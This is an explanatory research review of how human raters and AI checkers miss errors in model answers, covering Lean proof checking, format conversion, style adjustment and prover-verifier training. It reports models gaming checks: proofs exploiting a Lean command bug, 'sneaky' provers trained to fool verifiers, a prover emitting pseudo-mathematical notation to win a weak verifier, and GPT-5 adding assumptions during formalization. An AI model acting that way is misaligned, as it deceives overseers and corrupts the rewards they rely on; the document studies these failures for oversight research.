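If training rewards every proof that Lean accepts, a model that finds an empty statement can be rewarded for a false positive. Flaws in the checking software can also cause false positives. Before version 4.20.0, one Lean command could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked, and at least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this. Using the command, like using the word "python" in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, could earn approval whether or not the work was right.

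### Reading the statement

Comparing one formal statement with its original is a much smaller job than checking a long proof, but experts still make mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand, and reviewed each translation in depth. They then had AI models audit the translations, which revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50 that the human review had missed.

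In seven other papers, the audits found that the published theorem was false as written, usually because of a trivial omission. In one, the upper bound contains the logarithm of a certain size, so the bound fails when that size is 1 and the logarithm is 0. Specialists probably rule out such cases without noticing, so these gaps are easy to overlook in conventional mathematical prose.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of formal statements. It distinguishes mistranslations of a clear original from cases where the original was vague or did not match what its author meant. Browning and colleagues report that by October 2026 the collection held 3,604 statements and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections of unfaithful ones.

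AI auditors also raise false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems with various known defects. It detected 91% of the defects, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person still had to check each one. Newer models may be more precise, but Browning and colleagues do not report how many of their auditors' warnings were wrong.

An unexpectedly easy proof can also reveal a bad statement. The AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős because the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed until the trivial proof appeared. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes using the same idea deliberately. The researchers considered empty theorems the most important fault that Lean's approval could not rule out. They gave GPT-6 Astra several hours to prove a stronger result than they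 thought possible, or to refute one of the published results that their proof relied on. Success would have pointed to a faulty definition or assumption, but failure would be weaker evidence that there was none, because the agent might have missed a contradiction. The researchers also read the formal statements of their main results themselves.

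## Converting answers to a standard format before review

Most AI answers cannot be translated into Lean, but developers could still use format normalization, which converts every answer into one familiar format before anyone reviews it. If raters see only numbered steps, for example, a model cannot win their approval with an abstract template, and they get steady practice at checking one layout. However, the converter can introduce errors or correct ones that the rater was supposed to find.

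### From the model's answer to the rater's screen

Suppose a model answers the pencil problem with the template, which contains the false product 158. The converter receives the problem and this answer, and should return the same claims as numbered steps, beginning with "7 boxes of 24 pencils make 7 × 24 = 158 pencils". The rater reads the steps, perhaps with the template available on request, notices the error and rejects the answer.

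In ordinary RLHF, the reward has to go to the text the model wrote, so the template gets the low score even if the rater never read it. As long as the converter preserves the claims, the reward depends on them and not on the notation. Conversion does not teach the model to write clearly, because clear and obscure raw answers produce the same numbered steps. Developers who want clear raw answers could instead fine-tune the model on approved conversions.

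A converter that changes 158 to 168 and completes the sum correctly improves the product if users also receive the converted version. The same correction does harm if the model gets credit for the raw answer or if users receive the raw answer.

### From fixed rules to partly formal language

The converters that change an answer least follow fixed rules. A code formatter, for example, splits a program into instructions according to the rules of the programming language and lays them out again. In the online shop's program, it would move `ship(order);` to its own line, level with the "if", which makes the bug much easier to see. A working formatter doesn't change what the program does, so it cannot repair the bug. But it would usually leave 013 as it is, so misleading notation can remain.

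Fixed rules are less useful for prose. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a program that removed web markup from scientific abstracts and replaced special characters with plain ones. The program changed 46% of the abstracts that language models had rewritten and 17% of those written by people. Such rules make typography uniform, but they could not turn the pencil template into numbered steps.

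A required template makes the writer put the answer into the standard format. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI grading of handwritten calculus in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, using an answer sheet with separate boxes for the working and the final answer. Even this small change made the software that transcribed the handwriting misread final answers more often, because it relied on context and the final-answer box contained so little.

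Rewriting by a second model changes more. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) wanted experts to compare research proposals by people and by an AI without knowing which was which, so all the proposals followed one template and a language model then rewrote them in one style. In a small test, experts could tell AI proposals from human ones 50% of the time, no better than guessing. This shows that rewriting can hide where a text came from, but not that it helps anyone find flaws.

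A second model can also shorten an answer. In *OPV* (Wu, Kong et al., 2025), a model condensed long chains of thought into short solutions, leaving out failed attempts and repeated calculations. Experts then looked for the first wrong step in each solution, producing over 40,000 annotations. The summaries made this work cheaper, but the experiments compared AI checkers and did not compare experts reading summaries with experts reading the full reasoning.

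Translating an answer into a formal or partly formal language changes it the most. Translating whole proofs into Lean often fails. The best method in *ProofFlow* (2025) produced valid Lean syntax for only 37.5% of proofs, even with five attempts at each. A partly formal version is easier to produce because it keeps ordinary language, though it must list the assumptions and conclusions of each part.

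### A translator for a weaker checker

Kim and Lee separated solving a problem from explaining the solution. They first trained a solver to answer school word problems correctly, then left it unchanged while they trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a smaller AI checker. In a second, "sneaky" role, the translator received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. Over eight rounds, the checker learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the translator learned to earn higher scores from it.

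The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly, and the translations were correct on 56.9%, a difference of one problem. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable, using a version of Kirchner and colleagues' method, scored 22.3%. Translation therefore avoided the legibility tax in this experiment. The size of the gap between the translations and the single model is less informative, because the models were small and the single model's training stopped after four rounds. Kim and Lee add that the single model could not reason before writing its solution, which may also have lowered its accuracy.

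In this experiment, "faithful" means only that the translation gives the same final answer as the solver, which it did 99.8% of the time. Matching the answer was easy because the translator's prompt included the solver's answer and an instruction to end with it. The prompt also asked for the same reasoning, but the reward did not depend on it. In the pencil problem, a translator could correct 7 × 24 to 168, miscopy 38 as 48, and still reach 168 − 48 = 120 and the answer 12. This translation would count as faithful even though it replaces the solver's error with a different one.

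Translation can also leave out a step that a reader needs to check the answer. In one sample problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translation gives 42 and 126, then states the answer 168 without the addition. The sneaky translation gives the same two numbers and states the answer 126. Neither shows how it gets its answer, so a reader has to work out the last step to tell which is right. That is easy here but might not be on a harder problem. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

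In their theory, the translator is rewarded more for a more convincing version of the solver's answer, whether or not that answer is right. The faithful translator therefore has the same task as the sneaky one when the answer is wrong, as they acknowledge in an appendix. The experiment partly corrected this by using known answers to set the reward. When the solver was wrong, the reward fell as a translation's score rose above the average, although a below-average score reduced the reward even more. Developers can't make this correction for many of the questions they give raters, because they have no answer key.

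### Proofs in blocks

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, converted proofs into blocks that borrow the structure of formal proofs but keep ordinary mathematical language. Each block contains assumptions, a conclusion and an argument for it. The format also records which blocks rely on others and forbids circular arguments. In the basic version, an AI model does all the work:

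1. It rewrites the proof as blocks, with instructions not to "silently fix" anything.
2. It compares the blocks with the original and rewrites them if the meaning has changed. After three attempts, it moves on even if differences remain.
3. It checks each block separately, assuming that the earlier results it uses are correct.
4. It returns to the original proof and decides which of the reported errors are really there.

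One olympiad solution proved that a set could not contain both a number and its negative, and later wrongly concluded from this that all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample. The block format put the earlier result next to the argument that misused it, and the model caught the error. Zhou and colleagues' interactive graph may have helped people find faulty steps in a similar way.

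The hardest test used 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results. Expert referees had found 24 errors in 13 of them and judged the other three essentially flawless. GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors when it checked blocks and 54% when it checked the proofs directly. Of the errors it reported, 77% matched the referees' with blocks and 76% without. This test alone is weak evidence, because the improvement amounts to about three errors and Barkallah and colleagues had kept only proofs on which the referees agreed. Repeating the checks raised the share of errors found to 71% with blocks but hardly changed it without them.

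Checking blocks also did better in two larger tests, which used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. In 100 research papers with errors that their authors later corrected, checking blocks found more of the known errors and produced fewer reports that didn't match a known error. Each method still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. On 200 AI solutions to competition problems, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but checking blocks flagged 28% fewer correct steps per solution.

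Barkallah and colleagues also tested the process with parts removed. Without the comparison in step 2, results on the competition problems were slightly worse. When the model treated every error it had found in the blocks as an error in the original, the results were worse than if it had never converted the proofs. Mistakes in the conversion may not explain the whole drop, since in step 4 the model could also find errors it had missed. Even so, a reviewer who sees only the converted text could do worse than one who reads the original.

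When the model judged each original step separately, with the whole solution in view, it needed six runs to find as many errors as one direct check, so the benefit did not come only from checking smaller pieces. No people checked the blocks, so these tests do not show whether the format would help human raters.

### When the converter repairs the error

Suppose that raters miss 60% of errors in raw answers and 30% after conversion, but that the converter silently repairs a share h of the wrong answers. Raters approve the repaired versions, which no longer contain an error, and miss 30% of the errors in the rest. They therefore approve this share of the answers that were originally wrong:

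h + 0.3 × (1 − h) = 0.3 + 0.7h

Without conversion, raters would approve 60% of the wrong answers. Conversion helps only if the converter repairs less than 3/7 of them, or about 43%. If it repairs 10%, raters approve 37% of the wrong originals, and if it repairs half, they approve 65%.

Converting answers to a standard format can hide some of their errors from raters. Suppose conversion hides a share h of errors, and raters miss a share m₀ of errors in raw answers and a share m₁ of those still visible after conversion. Conversion then reduces the total share missed only if h is below (m₀ − m₁)/(1 − m₁).

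| Errors missed in raw answers | Errors missed after conversion | Conversion helps if h is below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 43% |
| 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 30% | 15% | 18% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |

If raters already find 90% of errors, converting answers first helps them only if the converter repairs very few errors, even if conversion would halve the number the raters miss.

Silent repair can also bring back the training problem that conversion was meant to solve. Suppose the converter repairs 10% of wrong answers written as plain steps but 50% of those written as templates, perhaps because templates need more rewriting. Raters then approve 37% of wrong answers in plain steps and 65% of those in templates. Training could therefore favour templates even though raters see only the converted answers.

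No known study has measured h for AI answers in unfamiliar formats. The closest evidence comes from models that transcribe images of text. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) planted misspellings in documents and asked 15 systems to copy the text. When traditional text-recognition software misread a word with scrambled letters, it never produced the correct spelling. Vision-language models produced the correct spelling in up to 59% of such misreadings, though one Google model never did.

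In a separate test, the small model Qwen3-VL-4B had to read one highlighted word per page. It corrected 4.9% of words with scrambled letters and 6.0% of words with letters swapped for similar-looking ones. It never corrected words made of random letters, which gave it no recognisable word to restore. If converters treat calculations in the same way, they are more likely to repair a small slip, such as 158 for 168, than an absurd number. Raters are also most likely to miss small slips.

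In the calculus project, GPT-4.1 mini sometimes corrected students' mathematics while transcribing it. Yu, Liu and colleagues report that this happened in fewer than 2% of samples when the prompt told the model not to correct errors. But h is a share of the wrong answers only, so if one answer in ten is wrong, repairs in 2% of all answers amount to 20% of the wrong ones. The model could also write a full solution when a student had left the box blank, until the researchers changed the prompt and printed headings in the boxes.

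An instruction not to correct errors is easy to add to the conversion prompt and worth including. One of the rewriting prompts in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) includes the line "Do not correct factual errors you encounter". The calculus transcriptions show that such an instruction reduces silent corrections but may not eliminate them.

### Added errors, lost steps and false fluency

Converters can also introduce errors. Wu and colleagues had experts examine 50 solutions that an AI checker had flagged in an existing dataset. Six were correct, and the checker had rejected two of these because a summary had left gaps in the reasoning. The experts looked only at flagged solutions, so their review could not show how often a summary had hidden a real error.

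A strange passage can also cause errors in the conversion of the ordinary text around it. In Lee and colleagues' transcription tests, changing about 5% of the characters on a page made one model up to 7.3 times as likely to misread the unchanged words. If a converter often damages correct answers in an unfamiliar format, training will discourage that format, but it will also penalize good answers.

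Translating into a formal language can add assumptions. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked models to translate logic problems into Lean and then prove the result without changing the translation. In 107 of 909 attempts, GPT-5 added an assumption at the proof stage, most often the conclusion it was supposed to prove. Comparing the two stages exposed these additions, but a mistranslation made at the start is harder to catch. In another test, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and an AI judge missed the change.

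Leaving out a step may be worse than adding a false one, because readers have no false statement to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and AI models found omissions the hardest flaws to detect. The six models caught 30–68% of omissions, but 70–94% of contradictions. A converter that shortens answers, as the one in the library example did, could therefore replace a visible error with a gap that few readers notice.

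Rewriting can also make a bad answer sound better than it is. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured 13 features of style in personal stories before and after language models revised them. These features changed by an average of 1.11 standard deviations when the models were told to improve the story, 1.16 when they were told only to rewrite it, and 0.76 when they were told to preserve the writer's voice. A rewriter may therefore polish a text without being asked to.

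Polishing an answer during conversion can remove useful warning signs, such as the contradictions that gave away some wrong arguments in Wen and colleagues' reading task. A converter that tidied up a contradiction would make the answer more convincing without making it more correct. But tidying helps when a messy answer is right, since Yu, Liu and colleagues found that an AI grader sometimes took marks off correct solutions because they were disorganised.

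Some answers stay hard to check even after a perfect conversion. If an argument takes forty steps where five would do, numbering the steps still leaves the rater with forty to check. The block format has the same limit, because a single block can contain an entire difficult proof. If the converter substituted a simpler argument, the rater would be checking the converter's reasoning instead of the model's.

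### Testing a converter

Developers can estimate h most directly by taking correct answers in several unfamiliar formats, planting one error in each, converting them and counting how many errors disappear. If the converter repairs none of 300 planted errors, its true repair rate for errors of that kind is probably below 1%. Converting some answers without planted errors would also show how often the converter adds mistakes.

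The planted errors need to resemble the model's real ones. In the single-word test, Qwen3-VL-4B corrected 10% of scrambled six-letter words but none with eight letters or more. Developers who tested only long words would have concluded that the model never makes corrections. Developers also need a separate estimate for each raw format, because an average could hide a high repair rate for templates.

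A second approach is to compare each conversion with its original. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, collected students' handwritten solutions to circuit problems, and experts checked transcriptions of 513 of them word for word. An AI judge then compared other models' transcriptions with the experts' versions. In a sample where people had found 326 transcription errors, the judge found 296 of them and reported 26 others that the people had not marked.

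Many transcription errors did not affect a student's grade because the marking scheme ignored those parts of the solution. Comparing only grades would have missed these errors, just as comparing only final answers can miss a change in the reasoning. However, the AI judge had a reliable transcription to work from. A judge comparing a template with its conversion must first understand the template, which may be difficult.

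Showing the reviewer the original text avoids some of this difficulty. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), an AI reviewer looks for errors in one part of a solution at a time, but it sees that part word for word, along with the full solution, so no rewriter can fix errors before the reviewer sees them. The reviewer still has to read the original notation, so this method suits long answers better than answers in unfamiliar formats.

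Planted errors and comparisons can both miss failures that nobody anticipated. Developers can look for these by giving a random sample of raw answers to experts who know the notation and have enough time. They then check whether ordinary raters approved the converted versions of the answers that the experts judged wrong. The share they approved directly estimates 0.3 + 0.7h from the earlier example. Experts are needed because ordinary raters in that example miss 60% of errors in raw answers.

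The sample has to be random. Sun and colleagues also built a filter that looked for likely transcription errors and sent 3.3% of assignments to human graders. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it cannot show how many errors the filter misses. One member of Si and colleagues' team compared every human proposal with its rewritten version, which is possible with 49 proposals but not with the many thousands of answers used in training. With a random sample, developers can also see whether raters approve more wrong answers from one raw format than from another, and therefore which formats training is likely to favour.

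## Changing what the rating rewards

Developers can also leave answers as the model wrote them and change what earns a reward. They can stop rewarding answers that raters could not follow, subtract the effect of style from the ratings, or train the model against a checker trained on convincing mistakes. Giving raters more time or help also changes the reward if they then approve fewer wrong answers.

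### Counting an uncheckable answer as failed

Kirchner and colleagues told raters who ran out of time to make their best guess. If those guesses are used in training, approval from a rater who read half the solution counts as much as approval from one who followed every line. A rating form could instead include a "could not check" option that earns the model no more reward than a rejection.

In the earlier illustration, raters approve 75% of answers in the unfamiliar format and 66% in the familiar one. Suppose they now mark a third of the unfamiliar answers as uncheckable, at the same rate whether right or wrong, and judge the rest as before. By the approval formula, the unfamiliar format's approval falls to 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.50, below the familiar format's 66%. Marking 12% would make the two approval rates equal.

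The rule has less effect on hard questions. If the model is right only 20% of the time, the approval rate is 0.65 in the unfamiliar format and 0.42 in the familiar one. Losing a third of its approvals lowers the unfamiliar format's rate to 0.43, which is still slightly higher than the familiar format's.

The new option changes the rewards only if raters use it for answers they would otherwise have approved. They already reject a quarter of the unfamiliar answers, and using the option only for those would leave the rewards unchanged. Raters must therefore admit that they did not follow something they were inclined to accept. They can't do this when they misread a text without noticing, as most of the Java students did with the base-eight number. Few participants in Lim and colleagues' experiment chose "I cannot determine" for flawed templates.

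Some rating schemes discourage raters from admitting that they can't judge an output. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, let fact-checkers choose "Can't confidently assess", but asked them to avoid it and scored it as incorrect. That is reasonable in a study of accuracy, but a rater whose pay depended on such a score would do better to guess. AI judges may also need encouragement to admit when they can't check something. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), annotators could label a passage "non-checkable", and the model whose labels came closest to theirs used that label too little.

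The rule's main drawback is that it punishes correct answers that are new or difficult. In the illustration, the share of correct unfamiliar answers that earn a reward falls from 85% to 57%. Under this rule, the reviewer who found OpenAI's chapter on Ehrhart's conjecture too compressed to verify would have failed a result that Lean had already confirmed. A model trained this way would learn to avoid unusual methods even when they are better, and the effect might be strongest on research problems, where those methods are most valuable.

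A milder rule that gave an uncheckable answer partial credit c would lose less. The unfamiliar format's average reward would then be 0.50 + c/3, which stays below 0.66 as long as c is under 0.48. Developers could also send the marked answers to experts and base the reward on the experts' verdict. This is expensive, but much cheaper than having experts read every answer.

Even when raters use the option well, it rewards answers they feel able to check. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, people felt able to check quotations that were in fact invented. The rule may therefore push a model to replace obscure errors with fluent ones.

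### Subtracting the effect of style

The operators of Chatbot Arena, the website where people vote between two answers, adjust its rankings for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, which adds terms to the formula that reward models also use:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The four z terms compare the answers' length, headings, lists and bold text, and each γ measures how much that feature sways voters. To calculate each z, LMSYS first divides the difference between the two answers' counts by their sum, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as nearly equal (0.02), while 40 against 20 counts as a large difference (0.33). It then puts the features on a common scale. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates all the β and γ values together, and the adjusted ranking uses only the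 β values.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. One more unit of length on the common scale would raise a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 56%. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031, so one more unit of any of these would raise that chance by less than one percentage point. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

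Some models moved a long way in the rankings, where several models can share a rank:

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for headings, lists and bold | Adjusted for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Developers could build the same terms into a reward model and leave them out when it scores answers. A model trained on those scores would then gain little from adding lists or padding. But the adjustment covers only the features that developers thought to include. Of the two pencil solutions, only the numbered one has a list, and neither has headings or bold text. Style control would cancel any small advantage from the list but ignore the Greek letters, so it would slightly help the template.

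The site's history shows how easily a list of features can be incomplete. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, published under the site's current name, added emojis and emotional tone to the list, and the rankings changed again, with Grok-3 falling and Claude 3.7 rising. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the operators corrected two more biases in votes from a new kind of contest. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The operators found these biases because they had enough votes to analyse. A notation that appears in one answer in a thousand would be much harder to spot.

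The effect of a feature also varies between tasks. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of search tools, because style affected those votes differently. A term for unfamiliar formats would have the same problem. In the earlier illustration, the unfamiliar format gains 23 points of approval when the model is right 20% of the time and loses 3 when it is right 95% of the time. If training used both kinds of question equally, the average advantage would be about 10 points. Subtracting 10 points everywhere would leave the format 13 points ahead on the hard questions, where it hides the most errors.

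The adjustment does not help raters find errors either. It can make the average reward of two formats equal, but raters still approve 60% of the wrong answers in the unfamiliar one, and those answers still receive higher rewards than correct answers that raters reject. The adjustment may also remove deserved credit. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning, which makes it both longer and better. Because the votes come from ordinary use of the site rather than an experiment, the analysis cannot separate the effect of length from that of quality. LMSYS planned randomised trials for this reason.

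### Training against a small checker

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make solutions easier to check without asking people to rate them during training. They call the model that writes solutions the prover and the model that checks them the verifier. They aim to approach completeness, where the verifier accepts the prover's correct solutions, and soundness, where even a deceptive prover cannot get a wrong solution accepted. In practice, this means a prover that is usually right and a verifier with a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate, where the false positive rate is measured on solutions written to deceive.

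The training uses school word problems with known answers, half for the prover and half for the verifier, and repeats these steps:

1. The verifier sees equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or "sneaky", chosen at random, and writes several solutions to a problem. A helpful prover should be right, and a sneaky one should be wrong in a way that is hard to notice.
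3. A solution that the verifier scores above the average for that group earns its score if it fits the role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Any solution with a below-average score gets −1, whatever the role.
4. The prover's new solutions, including its successful deceptions, join the examples for the next verifier, which starts again from its original state.

The helpful prover loses reward for a convincing mistake, unlike a model in ordinary RLHF, and each new verifier trains on the mistakes that fooled the previous one. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a stable outcome exists exactly when completeness and soundness are achievable, but their proof assumes an idealised prover that can be any function from problems to solutions, so it gives no guarantee for real models.

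The verifiers became harder to fool. When the researchers trained separate provers only to fool them, the attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, only attacks on the first-round verifier succeeded within 8,000 training steps.

#### What human raters could check

The main test used the same raters and time limit as the experiment on training for correct answers alone. Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and reached correct verdicts faster. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those from the model before training, and the prover solved far more problems. The training used no human ratings, so what made solutions easier for a small model to check seems to have made them easier for people too.

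The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. People caught most of its errors, but fewer in later rounds. This result comes from the same potentially flawed pilot as the test of the RLHF-like reward, so tiredness could explain the decline.

The errors did become less obvious. In one late example, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400. The sneaky solution calculates 1150/400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each should pay $75. The solution uses plain sentences and shows every calculation. In these examples, the prover rewarded for fooling a checker did not need strange notation.

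#### Checkers of the wrong size and checkers that learn a format

The method worked when the verifier's initial training used between about 1/1000 and 1/60 as much computing power as the prover's. With a verifier at 1/10,000, training became unstable. A prover trained with this verifier was asked how old someone's father is. It wrote sentence after sentence about introducing "useful notations" and then answered 385 dollars, when the correct answer is 45 years. This is the closest the experiments came to the concern about obscure formats, because the verifier was too weak to follow the mathematics and rewarded text that only resembled it.

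A verifier as large as the prover failed differently. It did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover became accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. They add that badly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

Format caused trouble even with a verifier of a suitable size. If helpful solutions look different from sneaky ones, the verifier can tell them apart by style without learning to check them. It would then reject correct answers written in the sneaky prover's style and approve wrong ones written in the helpful prover's style. At the end of the first round, a very small model could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly, but by the last round it did no better than chance. With another reward, which put fitting the role ahead of convincing the verifier,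 the roles remained easy to tell apart and training went worse.

#### The legibility tax

The checkable prover solved roughly 60% of the test problems, while the one trained only for correct answers solved roughly 80%. This loss of accuracy, called the legibility tax, can cancel much of the benefit of easier checking. Suppose people approve the checkable prover's answers at the illustrative rates for the familiar format, and the other prover's at the rates for the unfamiliar one. In every 100 answers, they would approve 30% of the checkable prover's 40 wrong answers and 60% of the other prover's 20, which is 12 wrong answers in each case. They would also approve 14 more correct answers from the second prover.

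That calculation favours the less legible model because the problems are easy for it. If both models solved only 20% of some harder set, then out of every 100 answers from each, people would approve 24 wrong ones from the more legible model and 48 from the other. The accuracy lost by training for legibility may also be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues note that they used one text both to find the answer and to explain it. A separate translator, like the one Kim and Lee later trained, can explain the answer without changing the solver's accuracy.

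A more basic limit is that training the verifier and rewarding the prover both require an answer key, and people's ratings matter most where there is none. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether a model trained to write checkable solutions in school mathematics also does so in legal advice or research, so developers would have to hope that it does.

### More time for raters

If raters miss errors because they run out of time, a longer limit should help. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with sufficient time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources. But among those with sufficient time, people who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, while people without access to one scored 44.3%.

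Time also helps less when people have already seen the AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues had 106 freelancers assess GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and researched each answer online for about 20 minutes. This research raised their confidence in the AI's wrong answers, though less than in its right ones. Participants who received no further help were right 74% of the time, compared with 75% if they had accepted every AI answer.

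Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer and scored 73% on average. Two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen one, though two did very badly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants found support for one of the AI's claims and took it as support for the conclusion.

These questions required specialist knowledge, so they are a poor guide to text whose only difficulty is an odd notation, like the pencil template. Extra time may therefore help more with unfamiliar formats than it did with Lojban, but none of these researchers varied the format.

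### Help from another AI

A second model could search for errors and show the rater what it finds. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and together the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, but they are probably common enough to matter. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged 92.3% of the points made by each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, and the share was 6 to 10 percentage points lower for AI reviewers.

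According to the approval formula, such a critic would have to expose 75% of the errors raters miss to remove the unfamiliar format's advantage at 60% accuracy, assuming it exposed the same share in both formats and raised no false alarms. If it helped only with the unfamiliar format, it would have to expose only 37.5%. Critics are therefore most useful for this purpose where raters miss the most errors, provided that the critic does not tend to miss them too.

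What an AI assistant shows raters also affects their accuracy. Jain and colleagues asked people to check sentences from Gemini's answers, and gave different groups different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. They focused on 280 sentences the AI was unsure about. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict was right, and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

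In a later round with the same pool of raters, the quoted evidence no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably through practice, though weaker raters may also have dropped out.

Showing people arguments for both sides may reduce this dependence. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, with 192 participants, reading AI arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the AI's preferred answer was wrong, but not overall. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested "evaluative" assistance, which sets out evidence for and against the options and leaves the choice to the person. When the AI was wrong, people with this help had about 11 times the odds of choosing the correct legal provision as people who saw conventional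 explanations. They had the most trouble with AI errors that were close to the right answer.

Raters who notice a problem may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound ratings, but revised their own ratings about as often after an error (21%) as after a sound rating (17%). If training uses only the final score, it loses much of what the experts noticed.

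Giving raters the same AI help can also make their mistakes more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who used the same AI critique to assess a research paper scored it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people is a small sample, but *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found a similar effect among 410 annotators. Those who saw an AI's suggested labels moved towards them and felt more confident, but didn't work any faster. Averaging many raters' scores reduces the effect of their separate mistakes, but not of a mistake they all took from the same AI.

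None of these studies of time and AI assistance compared familiar formats with unfamiliar ones. Critiques may be useful with an odd notation. If a critique reads "the template gives 7 × 24 as 158", the rater can check the multiplication without decoding any symbols. But a mistaken critique is harder to dismiss in such a format. The rater would have to understand the template to reject a false claim that β(s) should add 38 instead of subtracting it.
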